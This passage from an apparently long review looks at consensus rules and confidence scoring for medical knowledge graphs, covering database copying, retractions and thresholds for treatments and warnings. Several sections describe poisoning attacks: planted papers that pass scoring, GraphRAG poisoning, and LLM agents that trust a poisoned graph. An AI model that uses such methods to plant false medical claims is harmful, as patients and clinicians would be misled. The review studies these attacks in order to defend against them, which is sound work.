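Here b is the confidence of the original extraction and e is the strength of the evidence in the text. The multiplier m is 1 if the text states the fact explicitly, 0.85 if the text implies it, and 0.7 if the agent had to infer it. The adjustment a is +0.15 if earlier triples support the extracted one, +0.1 if it refines them, −0.3 if they contradict it, and 0 if it is new.

Suppose a planted paper states explicitly that drug X treats disease Y, and both b and e are 0.9. The score is 0.81 before any adjustment. Support from earlier triples would raise it to 0.96, and a contradiction would lower it to 0.51. The system sends triples that score between 0.35 and 0.7 to a vote among the agents, rejects those that score lower, and lets those that score higher skip the vote.

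If the graph contains nothing about drug X and disease Y, the planted triple counts as new, keeps its score of 0.81 and skips the vote. The comparison can also favour whichever claim arrives first. Once the false triple is in the graph, another paper that repeats it can gain 0.15, while a genuine paper reporting that drug X makes disease Y worse can lose 0.3.

Triples that get this far go through further checks, ending with a review by language-model agents responsible for particular subjects. These agents, which Bykampadi and colleagues call "domain experts", can approve, reject or revise a triple, or escalate it for later approval.

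The researchers tested the system on 100 scientific abstracts, using a reference list of correct triples. The table compares its results with those from inserting every extracted triple and from using a single language model as the reviewer.

| Method | Triples admitted | Share that exactly matched the reference | Share of reference triples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert everything | 2,881 | 6.6% | 27.1% |
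| One reviewer | 1,599 | 10.3% | 23.4% |
| MAGG | 1,077 | 12.9% | 19.9% |

MAGG nearly doubled precision but found fewer of the correct triples. The single reviewer achieved more than half of the improvement in precision. The low percentages partly reflect strict scoring, which counted a triple as wrong if its wording differed from the reference or if the reference list omitted it.

People also checked a sample of the triples against their source texts. They judged that the texts at least partly supported 85% of the 40 triples that only MAGG admitted, compared with 62.5% of the 40 that only the insert-everything method admitted.

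These results are evidence that MAGG reduces extraction errors, but not that it protects against poisoning. The reviewers checked triples only against their source texts, and a planted paper supports its own false claim. The tests also didn't use medical data. MAGG processed about 2.7 times as much text per document as the simplest method, so running it on millions of papers would be expensive.

### Direct tests against attacks

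Two of the studies discussed earlier tested related defences against deliberate poisoning, though not on medical data. Liang and colleagues added a trust rating to every passage before GraphRAG processed it, giving clean passages 5 out of 5 and passages from questionable sources 3. On general-knowledge questions, the success rate of their GRAGPoison attack fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

Two other defences had a much smaller effect. Rewording the question, or letting the language model draw on its own knowledge, lowered the success rate by less than six percentage points in all four subjects tested, including medicine.

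However, the researchers set the ratings themselves, knowing which passages they had planted. Someone building a real graph wouldn't know this, and would probably give the top rating to a fabricated paper in a respected journal. Even with such well-informed ratings, the attack worked almost half the time. One possible reason is that a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't sound very bad. Another is that GraphRAG may have dropped some ratings when it rewrote the passages as descriptions of entities and relations.

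*Oracle Poisoning* also describes a test in which AI agents could check the invented security function against a second source. With only the graph to consult, all three models in this test accepted the false claim every time. Once they could also search the program's source code, where the function was missing, the share of answers that simply followed the graph fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 25% for GPT-5-mini.

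Each model had only ten trials, and GPT-5-mini's 25% is two answers out of eight, because two trials failed. Some of the other answers weren't clear rejections, including four of Claude's ten, which were mixed.

Still, the second source helped more than telling the models to be careful. Instructing them to verify tool results independently had no measurable effect. In another test, the researchers asked the models to reconsider the quality of their evidence without mentioning any particular threat. The models then doubted poisoned and clean data equally often. Claude, for example, doubted both in every trial.

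A medical graph would benefit less from cross-checking because it rarely has such a good second source. The software graph describes the source code itself, so if it lists a function that isn't in the code, the graph is wrong. A second drug database is only another description of the evidence, and it might omit drug X because it is incomplete. The nearest medical equivalent to the source code would be the original patient data from a trial, which graph builders seldom have.

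Neither experiment tested a k-of-n consensus rule, and no other study discussed here tested one against deliberate poisoning of a medical graph. The case for using such a rule in medicine therefore rests on reasoning about how attackers and errors behave, and on tests in other settings.

### Withdrawing a triple

Journals retract papers and databases correct their entries, so a builder needs a way to withdraw support for a triple. This is easy if the graph stores each source's support separately. Suppose the graph admits a triple only if at least two of five databases list it, and exactly two list (drug X, treats, disease Y). If one of them deletes its entry, the triple no longer qualifies. If both relied on the same retracted paper, neither should count, but the builder can find this out only if the provenance records include the paper.

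Under iKraph's formula, three papers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.975. If a journal retracts the first paper, a builder who stored each paper's probability can recalculate from the other two and get 0.75. With only the combined score, the builder would have to extract the evidence again.

For investigators who need old versions, ClinVar keeps the previous version of a record whenever a submitter updates it.

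Deleting the false triple doesn't undo everything derived from it. In the invented link prediction example, drug X would still rank first for disease Y until the builders retrained the model. They also have to regenerate any saved answers, and any summaries that a system like GraphRAG wrote while the triple was in the graph. In a system like MAGG, later triples may have gained confidence because they agreed with the false one, so the builders would need to rescore them.

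TCMaster has a partial solution. To speed up searches, its builders created 28.75 million shortcuts, each linking a prescription directly to a protein that one of its ingredients may act on. When an expert changes the confidence of an underlying link, the software marks the affected shortcuts as out of date and recalculates them in the next scheduled rebuild. Until then, a search that uses one of them could still return a result based on a link the expert has rejected. Building all the shortcuts takes about 74 minutes, so a builder could do it often.

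The shortcuts also have a fixed confidence of 0.8075, even though every path of this kind in the team's cutoff test scored below 0.35. A user who set a cutoff of 0.5 would therefore exclude the evidence but still see the conclusion drawn from it.

A correction to a triple has to reach every graph that copied it. The SemMedDB data that NCATS Translator describes is a subset of RTX-KG2, which imported an earlier release of SemMedDB. If SemMedDB removed a retracted paper's claims today, they would stay in Translator's copy until RTX-KG2 imported the corrected release and Translator imported the new RTX-KG2.

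## When does consensus fail or reject true facts?

A consensus rule can admit a false triple when several databases share a mistake, and it can reject a true triple that only one database lists. Both problems occur in medical databases. Builders can reduce them, but most remedies need better provenance records than graphs usually keep.

### Databases that copy from one another

In the earlier example, the five databases made errors independently. If all five instead copy from one upstream source, they all contain a given false triple whenever that source does. The chance of accepting the triple is then 2%, whether the rule requires one database or all five.

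Suppose this happens for 30% of triples, and the databases work independently on the rest. A two-source rule then admits

0.7 × 0.38% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.87%

of false triples, more than twice the original 0.38%. Requiring three databases lowers the figure only to 0.61%, compared with 0.008% without copying. Even requiring all five can't bring it below 0.6%. Copying also costs true facts. The two-source rule now keeps 72% of them instead of 81%, because five copies of an incomplete source all have the same gaps.

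Databases do pass errors to one another, although the 30% is invented. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens with genes and proteins. A researcher submits a gene sequence to GenBank, a public archive, with notes on what the gene does. Other databases create their own records from the submission, and software may copy the notes to similar genes that arrive later. The copies often don't record where the notes came from, so a curator who finds a mistake may be unable to trace it. In GenBank, only the original submitter can correct the mistake.

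Much of the copied material never came from an experiment. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* cites a 2017 count of UniProt, a major protein database, in which 214,000 proteins had labels for the reactions they speed up. Only about 7,000 of these labels were based on experimental evidence, and software had supplied the rest.

Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, traced copying in UniProt by looking for identical sentences. In 2012, the automatically written part contained about 26.7 million sentences, but only 8,131 different ones. Even in the part that experts reviewed, the average sentence appeared in about nine entries. Some sentences remained in other entries after curators had removed them from the ones where they first appeared. Bell and colleagues examined a sample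 of these sentences and judged some to be wrong.

Databases can also copy data from each other in a circle. PubChem, a large public database of chemicals, accepts deposits from many organisations and supplies data to other databases, some of which may later send the same data back. *Three pillars for ensuring public access and integrity of chemical databases* (Williams and Richard, 2025) reports that this can amplify errors. Williams saw it happen when ChemSpider, a database he helped build, took in data from PubChem.

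None of these studies measured how often false treatment links spread in this way. Copying can spread corrections as well as errors. *Term Matrix*, a paper on quality control in a widely used catalogue of gene functions, notes that fixing one widely copied error can improve hundreds or thousands of entries.

Two databases can share an error without copying from each other if their curators read the same paper. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, studied 887 retracted papers about microRNAs, small molecules that help to control genes. Journals gave paper mills as a reason for about a third of the retractions. The median time from publication to retraction was 22 months, so two curators could easily have accepted the same fabricated paper before the journal retracted it. Retraction might not have alerted them either, since only 19 of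 478 sampled citations made after retraction mentioned it.

A builder can count the original evidence instead of the databases, so that two databases citing the same trial for (drug X, treats, disease Y) get one vote between them. This works only if the databases list their references, and it would exclude some real treatments that are supported by only one large trial.

### Can software detect copying?

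When references are missing, software can look for signs of copying in the data itself. Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared true facts, because two accurate databases will share many true facts even if neither copied the other, but they are much less likely to contain the same errors.

Dong and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. Suppose two databases list the doses of many drugs, their accuracies are A₁ and A₂, and each dose has m possible wrong values. If the databases are independent, the chance that they give the same wrong dose for a particular drug is

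(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) ÷ m

If the second database copies a share c of its entries from the first, the chance is

c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) ÷ m

The table compares the two cases when both databases are 95% accurate, m is 100 and c is 20%.

| Entries for one drug | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct dose | 90.25% | 91.2% | Multiplied by 1.01 |
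| Same wrong dose | 0.0025% | 1.0% | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different doses | 9.7% | 7.8% | Multiplied by 0.8 |

One shared mistake is therefore far stronger evidence of copying than one shared fact, but only when there are many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question, such as whether drug X treats disease Y, has only one wrong answer (m = 1), so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only about 5.

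Copying can reverse the result of a vote. Dong and colleagues give an example in which three sources vote on where five computer scientists work. They then add two sources that copy from the least accurate of the three, and a simple vote among all five sources gives the wrong employer for three of the scientists. Ignoring the copied entries restores the correct answers.

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds a clue for detecting databases that copy only some of their entries. If a database is much less accurate on the entries it shares with another database than on the rest, it probably copied the shared ones.

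*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that these methods fail when the copied source is accurate, because the copies then share few mistakes. Dong and colleagues' basic version also assumes that no two sources copy from each other and that all copying is direct. Chemical databases exchange data with each other, which breaks both assumptions. *SmartMTD* (2017) handles longer chains of copying by treating the sources as a network and looking for suspicious agreement across all of it, especially on claims that seem unlikely to be true.

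Copy-detection software has to recognise a planted triple as false before it can treat agreement on it as suspicious. If three databases have copied the triple and nobody contradicts it, the software will probably classify it as true. It would then multiply the odds of copying by about 1.01, when the correct factor might be 5 or 400. Records of who imported what are much more reliable, so builders should use detection software mainly to look for undocumented imports.

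### True facts that only one database lists

Researchers have compared databases that list drug interactions, where taking two drugs together can cause harm or stop one of them working. These comparisons give a rough idea of how many facts a consensus rule would reject.

The largest comparison is *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022). It compared the British National Formulary, a standard British prescribing guide, with the French medicines agency's official list and Micromedex, a commercial database used widely in the United States. Smaller comparisons include *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, which covers blood thinners in Switzerland, and *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential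 herb-drug interactions* looked at herbal medicines that patients in Vietnam took alongside ordinary drugs.

| Subject | Databases | Interactions in at least one | In at least two | In all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 3 | 121,351 | 22% | 5.7% |
| Blood thinners | 3 | 2,496 | 36% | 13.2% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 3 | 1,684 | 47% | 18.9% |
| Herbal medicines | 4 | 120 | 13% | 1.7% |

In the invented example, where each database lists half of all true facts, a two-of-three rule would keep 57% of the true facts that appear in at least one database. The real databases overlap less than those in the example. In the largest comparison, the overlap is so small that the rule would keep only 22% of the interactions.

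Not all of those are real losses, because some interactions that only one database lists may be doubtful or wrong. Part of the gap also exists because the databases cover different drugs. Among drugs that all three covered, 44% of the interactions appeared in at least two. The researchers also copied the databases at different times between 2018 and 2020, so some entries may have been missing only because one copy was older.

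Databases with different purposes overlap least. *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years*, a Danish study, combined 15 sources that together listed about 2.6 million interactions, and found little overlap among them. Some of these sources cover only drugs for HIV or cancer, so the absence of a heart drug from them is not evidence for or against its safety.

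Drug databases agree more on important interactions. Kontsioti and colleagues found that interactions rated critical were more likely to appear in several databases. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* compared DrugBank with a drug reference from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Each contained only 24–30% of the other's interactions overall, but about 70% of the other's interactions that were on a separate reference list of 360.

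All of these figures are for interactions. Treatment links may overlap more across databases, at least for approved uses, because regulators publish those and any database can include them.

There is less evidence on whole disease graphs. In *Development and Implementation of Auto Curation Strategies for Indication-Wide Knowledge Graphs*, Bhat compared a curated Alzheimer's disease graph of 12,455 triples with two other resources. None of its triples exactly matched any of the 218 from KEGG, a database of biological pathways, because the two used different names for their relations. When Bhat ignored the relations and accepted approximate matches between names, 306 pairs of entities matched. In a similar comparison with PrimeKG, which has more than four million relations, 1,281 pairs matched.

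The change from zero to 306 shows how much the result depends on the matching method. There are fewer than 306 KEGG triples, so the software probably matched some KEGG pairs to several pairs in the other graph. Because the software ignored relations, it would have counted "drug X treats disease Y" and "drug X causes disease Y" as agreement.

### New findings, rare diseases and new drugs

A consensus rule rejects the largest share of true facts on the topics that databases cover least. Suppose each of five databases lists a well-known fact with probability 0.5 and a fact about a rare disease with probability 0.1.

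| | In at least one database | In at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 97% | 81% |
| Fact about a rare disease | 41% | 8% |

Requiring a second database to list each fact removes about a sixth of the well-known facts found in at least one database, but four fifths of the facts about rare diseases. Patients with rare diseases may also have fewer alternative treatments, so each lost fact could matter more.

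A two-source rule also delays new findings until a second database adds them. The French interactions list, for example, is updated once a year. Almost everything known about a new drug is a new finding, so the graph may contain very little about it at first.

The Scorpius experiment found that rare and new drugs are also the easiest to promote with a fake paper, so relaxing the consensus rule for these drugs would help attackers as well as patients. Requiring support from a fixed share of the databases that cover a drug would have the same effect. If only two databases cover it and the share is half, a single entry is enough.

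A better option is to keep the strict rule and store single-source triples about rare or new drugs as unconfirmed until an expert checks them.

### Conflicts and agreements that aren't real

Counting votes among databases makes sense only if their entries describe the same situation. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* notes that two relations between the same entities can look contradictory even though each is accurate in its own setting. For example, one database may recommend aspirin for fever in adults while another warns against it in children, in whom it can cause a rare but dangerous illness. If the triples omit the patient's age, the two entries appear to conflict. Leaving out doses or dates causes similar problems.

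Severity ratings are especially hard to compare. The multiple sclerosis study found 110 interactions that one database rated mild and another severe. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three databases' ratings of 107 interactions involving blood thinners. Micromedex rated 61% of them as major, compared with 22% for Drugs.com and 16% for Lexicomp.

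Some of these differences may be real disagreements about risk, but the scales also measure different things. According to Kontsioti and colleagues, the British guide grades interactions by how much they could harm the patient, while the French list grades them by what the doctor should do. If an interaction is dangerous but easy to manage with a blood test, the two ratings would differ even if the experts agreed about everything.

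False agreement is more dangerous because it can let a false triple through. It often starts when software maps drug names to identifiers. Kontsioti and colleagues merged metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate, two forms of a heart drug, under the name metoprolol. This is reasonable for most interactions, but only the succinate is approved for heart failure in the United States, so a graph that merged them could wrongly show both as approved for it.

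Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, measured how often such mapping goes wrong. They ran two standard programs, MetaMap and scispaCy, on 40 answer options from medical exam questions and manually checked every link to a concept in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). They separately counted links that were correct but too general to be useful.

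| Links | Total | Correct | Too general | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | 180 | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| scispaCy | 122 | 47% | 19% | 34% |
| Returned by both | 83 | 54% | 22% | 24% |

The last row, derived from the paper's counts, is in effect a small test of a two-source rule. Requiring the two programs to agree made the links more accurate, but about a quarter were still wrong, so the programs evidently make many of the same mistakes. The rule also rejected 31 of the 76 correct links that at least one program had found. The sample is small, and short exam answers are probably harder to map than drug database entries, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere.

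### One trusted name, many versions

Zeng and colleagues also reviewed 25 studies that used the UMLS to help language models answer medical questions or do similar tasks. The UMLS is a collection of 190 medical vocabularies, and its publisher updates it twice a year. Twenty-one of the studies didn't report which release they used. The other four used four different releases, which contained between 3.4 and 4.7 million concepts.

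No study used a complete release of UMLS. The graphs that researchers called "UMLS" ranged from 1.75 to 4.88 million triples, depending on which vocabularies and relations they kept. Three systems kept only two vocabularies, DrugBank and a database of diseases. In Zeng and colleagues' test, a similar restriction removed more than 98% of the concepts that software could otherwise link to exam questions.

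A vote that treats "UMLS" as one source can therefore reject a true fact or accept a false one. If one graph contains (drug X, treats, disease Y) and another doesn't, the second may have left out the vocabulary that lists it. And if a builder counts DrugBank and a UMLS graph as two sources, one DrugBank entry could supply both votes. To prevent this, the builder needs to record the release and original vocabulary behind each triple, and count votes by vocabulary.

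### Sources that earn trust before lying

The failures so far can happen without an attacker. A deliberate attacker can also exploit the weights in truth discovery.

*Attack under Disguise* (2018) describes an attack on a system that combines workers' answers to multiple-choice questions. The malicious workers agree with the honest ones on questions where they are unlikely to change the result, which makes them look reliable, and give false answers on questions where they can change it.

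Fang and colleagues used the same idea in their attack on systems that average numerical estimates. When a fifth of the workers were malicious, the system gave them higher trust weights than it gave the honest ones, so it could not identify them by looking for low weights. The attacker in this test could see all the honest answers, which is a strong assumption for many systems but a fair one for public medical databases.

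In one test, 38 honest workers rated the emotion in short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. Adding about four malicious workers shifted the results by an average squared distance of 94, or roughly 10 points on the scale. A shift like that would matter for a drug's dose, but the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could add a false treatment link.

The defences helped less as the number of attackers grew. In a weather forecast test where 30% of workers were malicious, taking the median of several groups still left a squared error of 14.6, which corresponds to nearly four degrees. Removing the most influential workers did better, but that method was given the number of attackers, which a graph builder wouldn't know.

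*Safeguarding the Truth of High-Value Price Oracle Task* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied sources that are honest about small matters and lie when the stakes are high. It looked at financial contracts that pay out automatically according to prices reported by outside sources. A source could report correctly on many one-dollar transactions, lie about a million-dollar one, and then rebuild its reputation on small transactions.

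Their defence changes how the system calculates trust. Instead of relying only on a source's record, it also considers how the source's current answer compares with the others:

weight = γ × past credibility + (1 − γ) × credibility after the current answer

where γ is between 0 and 1. For example, if a source's past credibility is 0.9, its current answer would reduce this to 0.1, and γ is 0.5, its weight falls to 0.5 before the lie can do its full damage. The system also takes the value of each transaction into account when it updates credibility, so a source can't easily make up for an expensive lie with many cheap truths. In tests with this type of attack, the method reduced the error in the reported prices by 65.8% compared with an earlier method.

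A medical graph could similarly give more weight to a database's past accuracy on triples that affect treatment than on trivial ones. But the method assumes that most sources are honest and report on the same price, whereas a false claim about a new use of drug X may have no other entry to compare it with. A simpler protection is to give every chosen database one equal vote. An attacker who spends years building a good reputation then gains only that vote, but the graph's builder can no longer trust accurate databases more.

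### When every trusted database is wrong

Independent experts can make the same mistake if their whole field shares a false belief. For decades, doctors avoided giving beta blockers, such as metoprolol, to patients with heart failure because the drugs weaken the heartbeat. Trials in the 1990s then showed that some of them help these patients live longer. A consensus rule applied in 1990 would have accepted the warning against beta blockers and rejected them as a treatment for heart failure.

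In a more recent example from chemistry, *Structural revisions of small molecules reported to cross-link G-quadruplex DNA in vivo* reports that chemists had repeatedly assigned the wrong structure to certain compounds, even though earlier papers had explained the reaction that produces the correct one. Six papers described making or using one of these compounds under its wrong structure, and three searches of a US National Cancer Institute collection identified it as promising. Misassigned structures also appear in ChEMBL, an expert-curated database, and in the long-established records of the Chemical Abstracts Service.

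No value of k can solve this problem, because the databases agree. Checking the dates of the evidence helps a little. If every entry that supports a warning cites evidence from the 1980s and one database cites a large trial from last year, a curator should look at the trial. But the software shouldn't automatically prefer the newer claim, because the KEPo attack succeeded by making false claims look like the latest finding. Builders also need to recheck old triples, because a fact that passed the rule ten years ago may no longer be well supported.

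### Why treatments and warnings need different thresholds

The right number of sources also depends on what happens if the graph is wrong. A false treatment link could lead a patient to take a useless or harmful drug. Leaving out a true one may do less damage if other treatments are available. For warnings, the omission is usually worse. A false warning that two drugs interact may cause an unnecessary blood test, while a missing one could kill someone.

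Let H be the harm from admitting a false triple and M the harm from leaving out a true one. Admitting a triple does more good than harm on average if

odds that the triple is true > H ÷ M

If a false treatment link is ten times as harmful as a missing one, the graph should include a treatment link only if the odds that it is true are better than 10 to 1. If a missing warning is ten times as harmful as a false one, odds of 1 to 10 are enough to include a warning.

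The table applies the earlier formula to five independent databases. The first column of odds assumes that true and false candidates are equally common, and the second assumes 100 false candidates for every true one.

| Databases listing the triple | Odds if equally common | Odds if 100 false per true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 59 |
| 2 of 5 | 83 to 1 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 3 of 5 | 4,000 to 1 | 41 to 1 |

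In the first case, a warning needs one database and a treatment needs two. In the second, a warning needs two and a treatment needs three. A single threshold would either admit treatments on weak evidence or discard useful warnings. For example, DrugBank contained only 146 of the 360 interactions on the Veterans Affairs reference list, so a rule that required both sources would have dropped the other 214.

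A low threshold for warnings also has risks. Doctors who see too many false alerts start to ignore real ones, and a patient who reads a false warning may stop taking a drug that works. A company could plant warnings about a competitor's product. The lower threshold should therefore apply only to databases that outsiders can't easily write to, and a warning with only one source should appear beside a treatment link without removing it.

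A relation's subject matter can be a poor guide to which threshold to use. The triple (drug X, is safe during, pregnancy) is about safety, but it is a reassurance rather than a warning. If it is false, a pregnant woman may take a drug that harms her baby, so it needs at least as much support as a treatment link.
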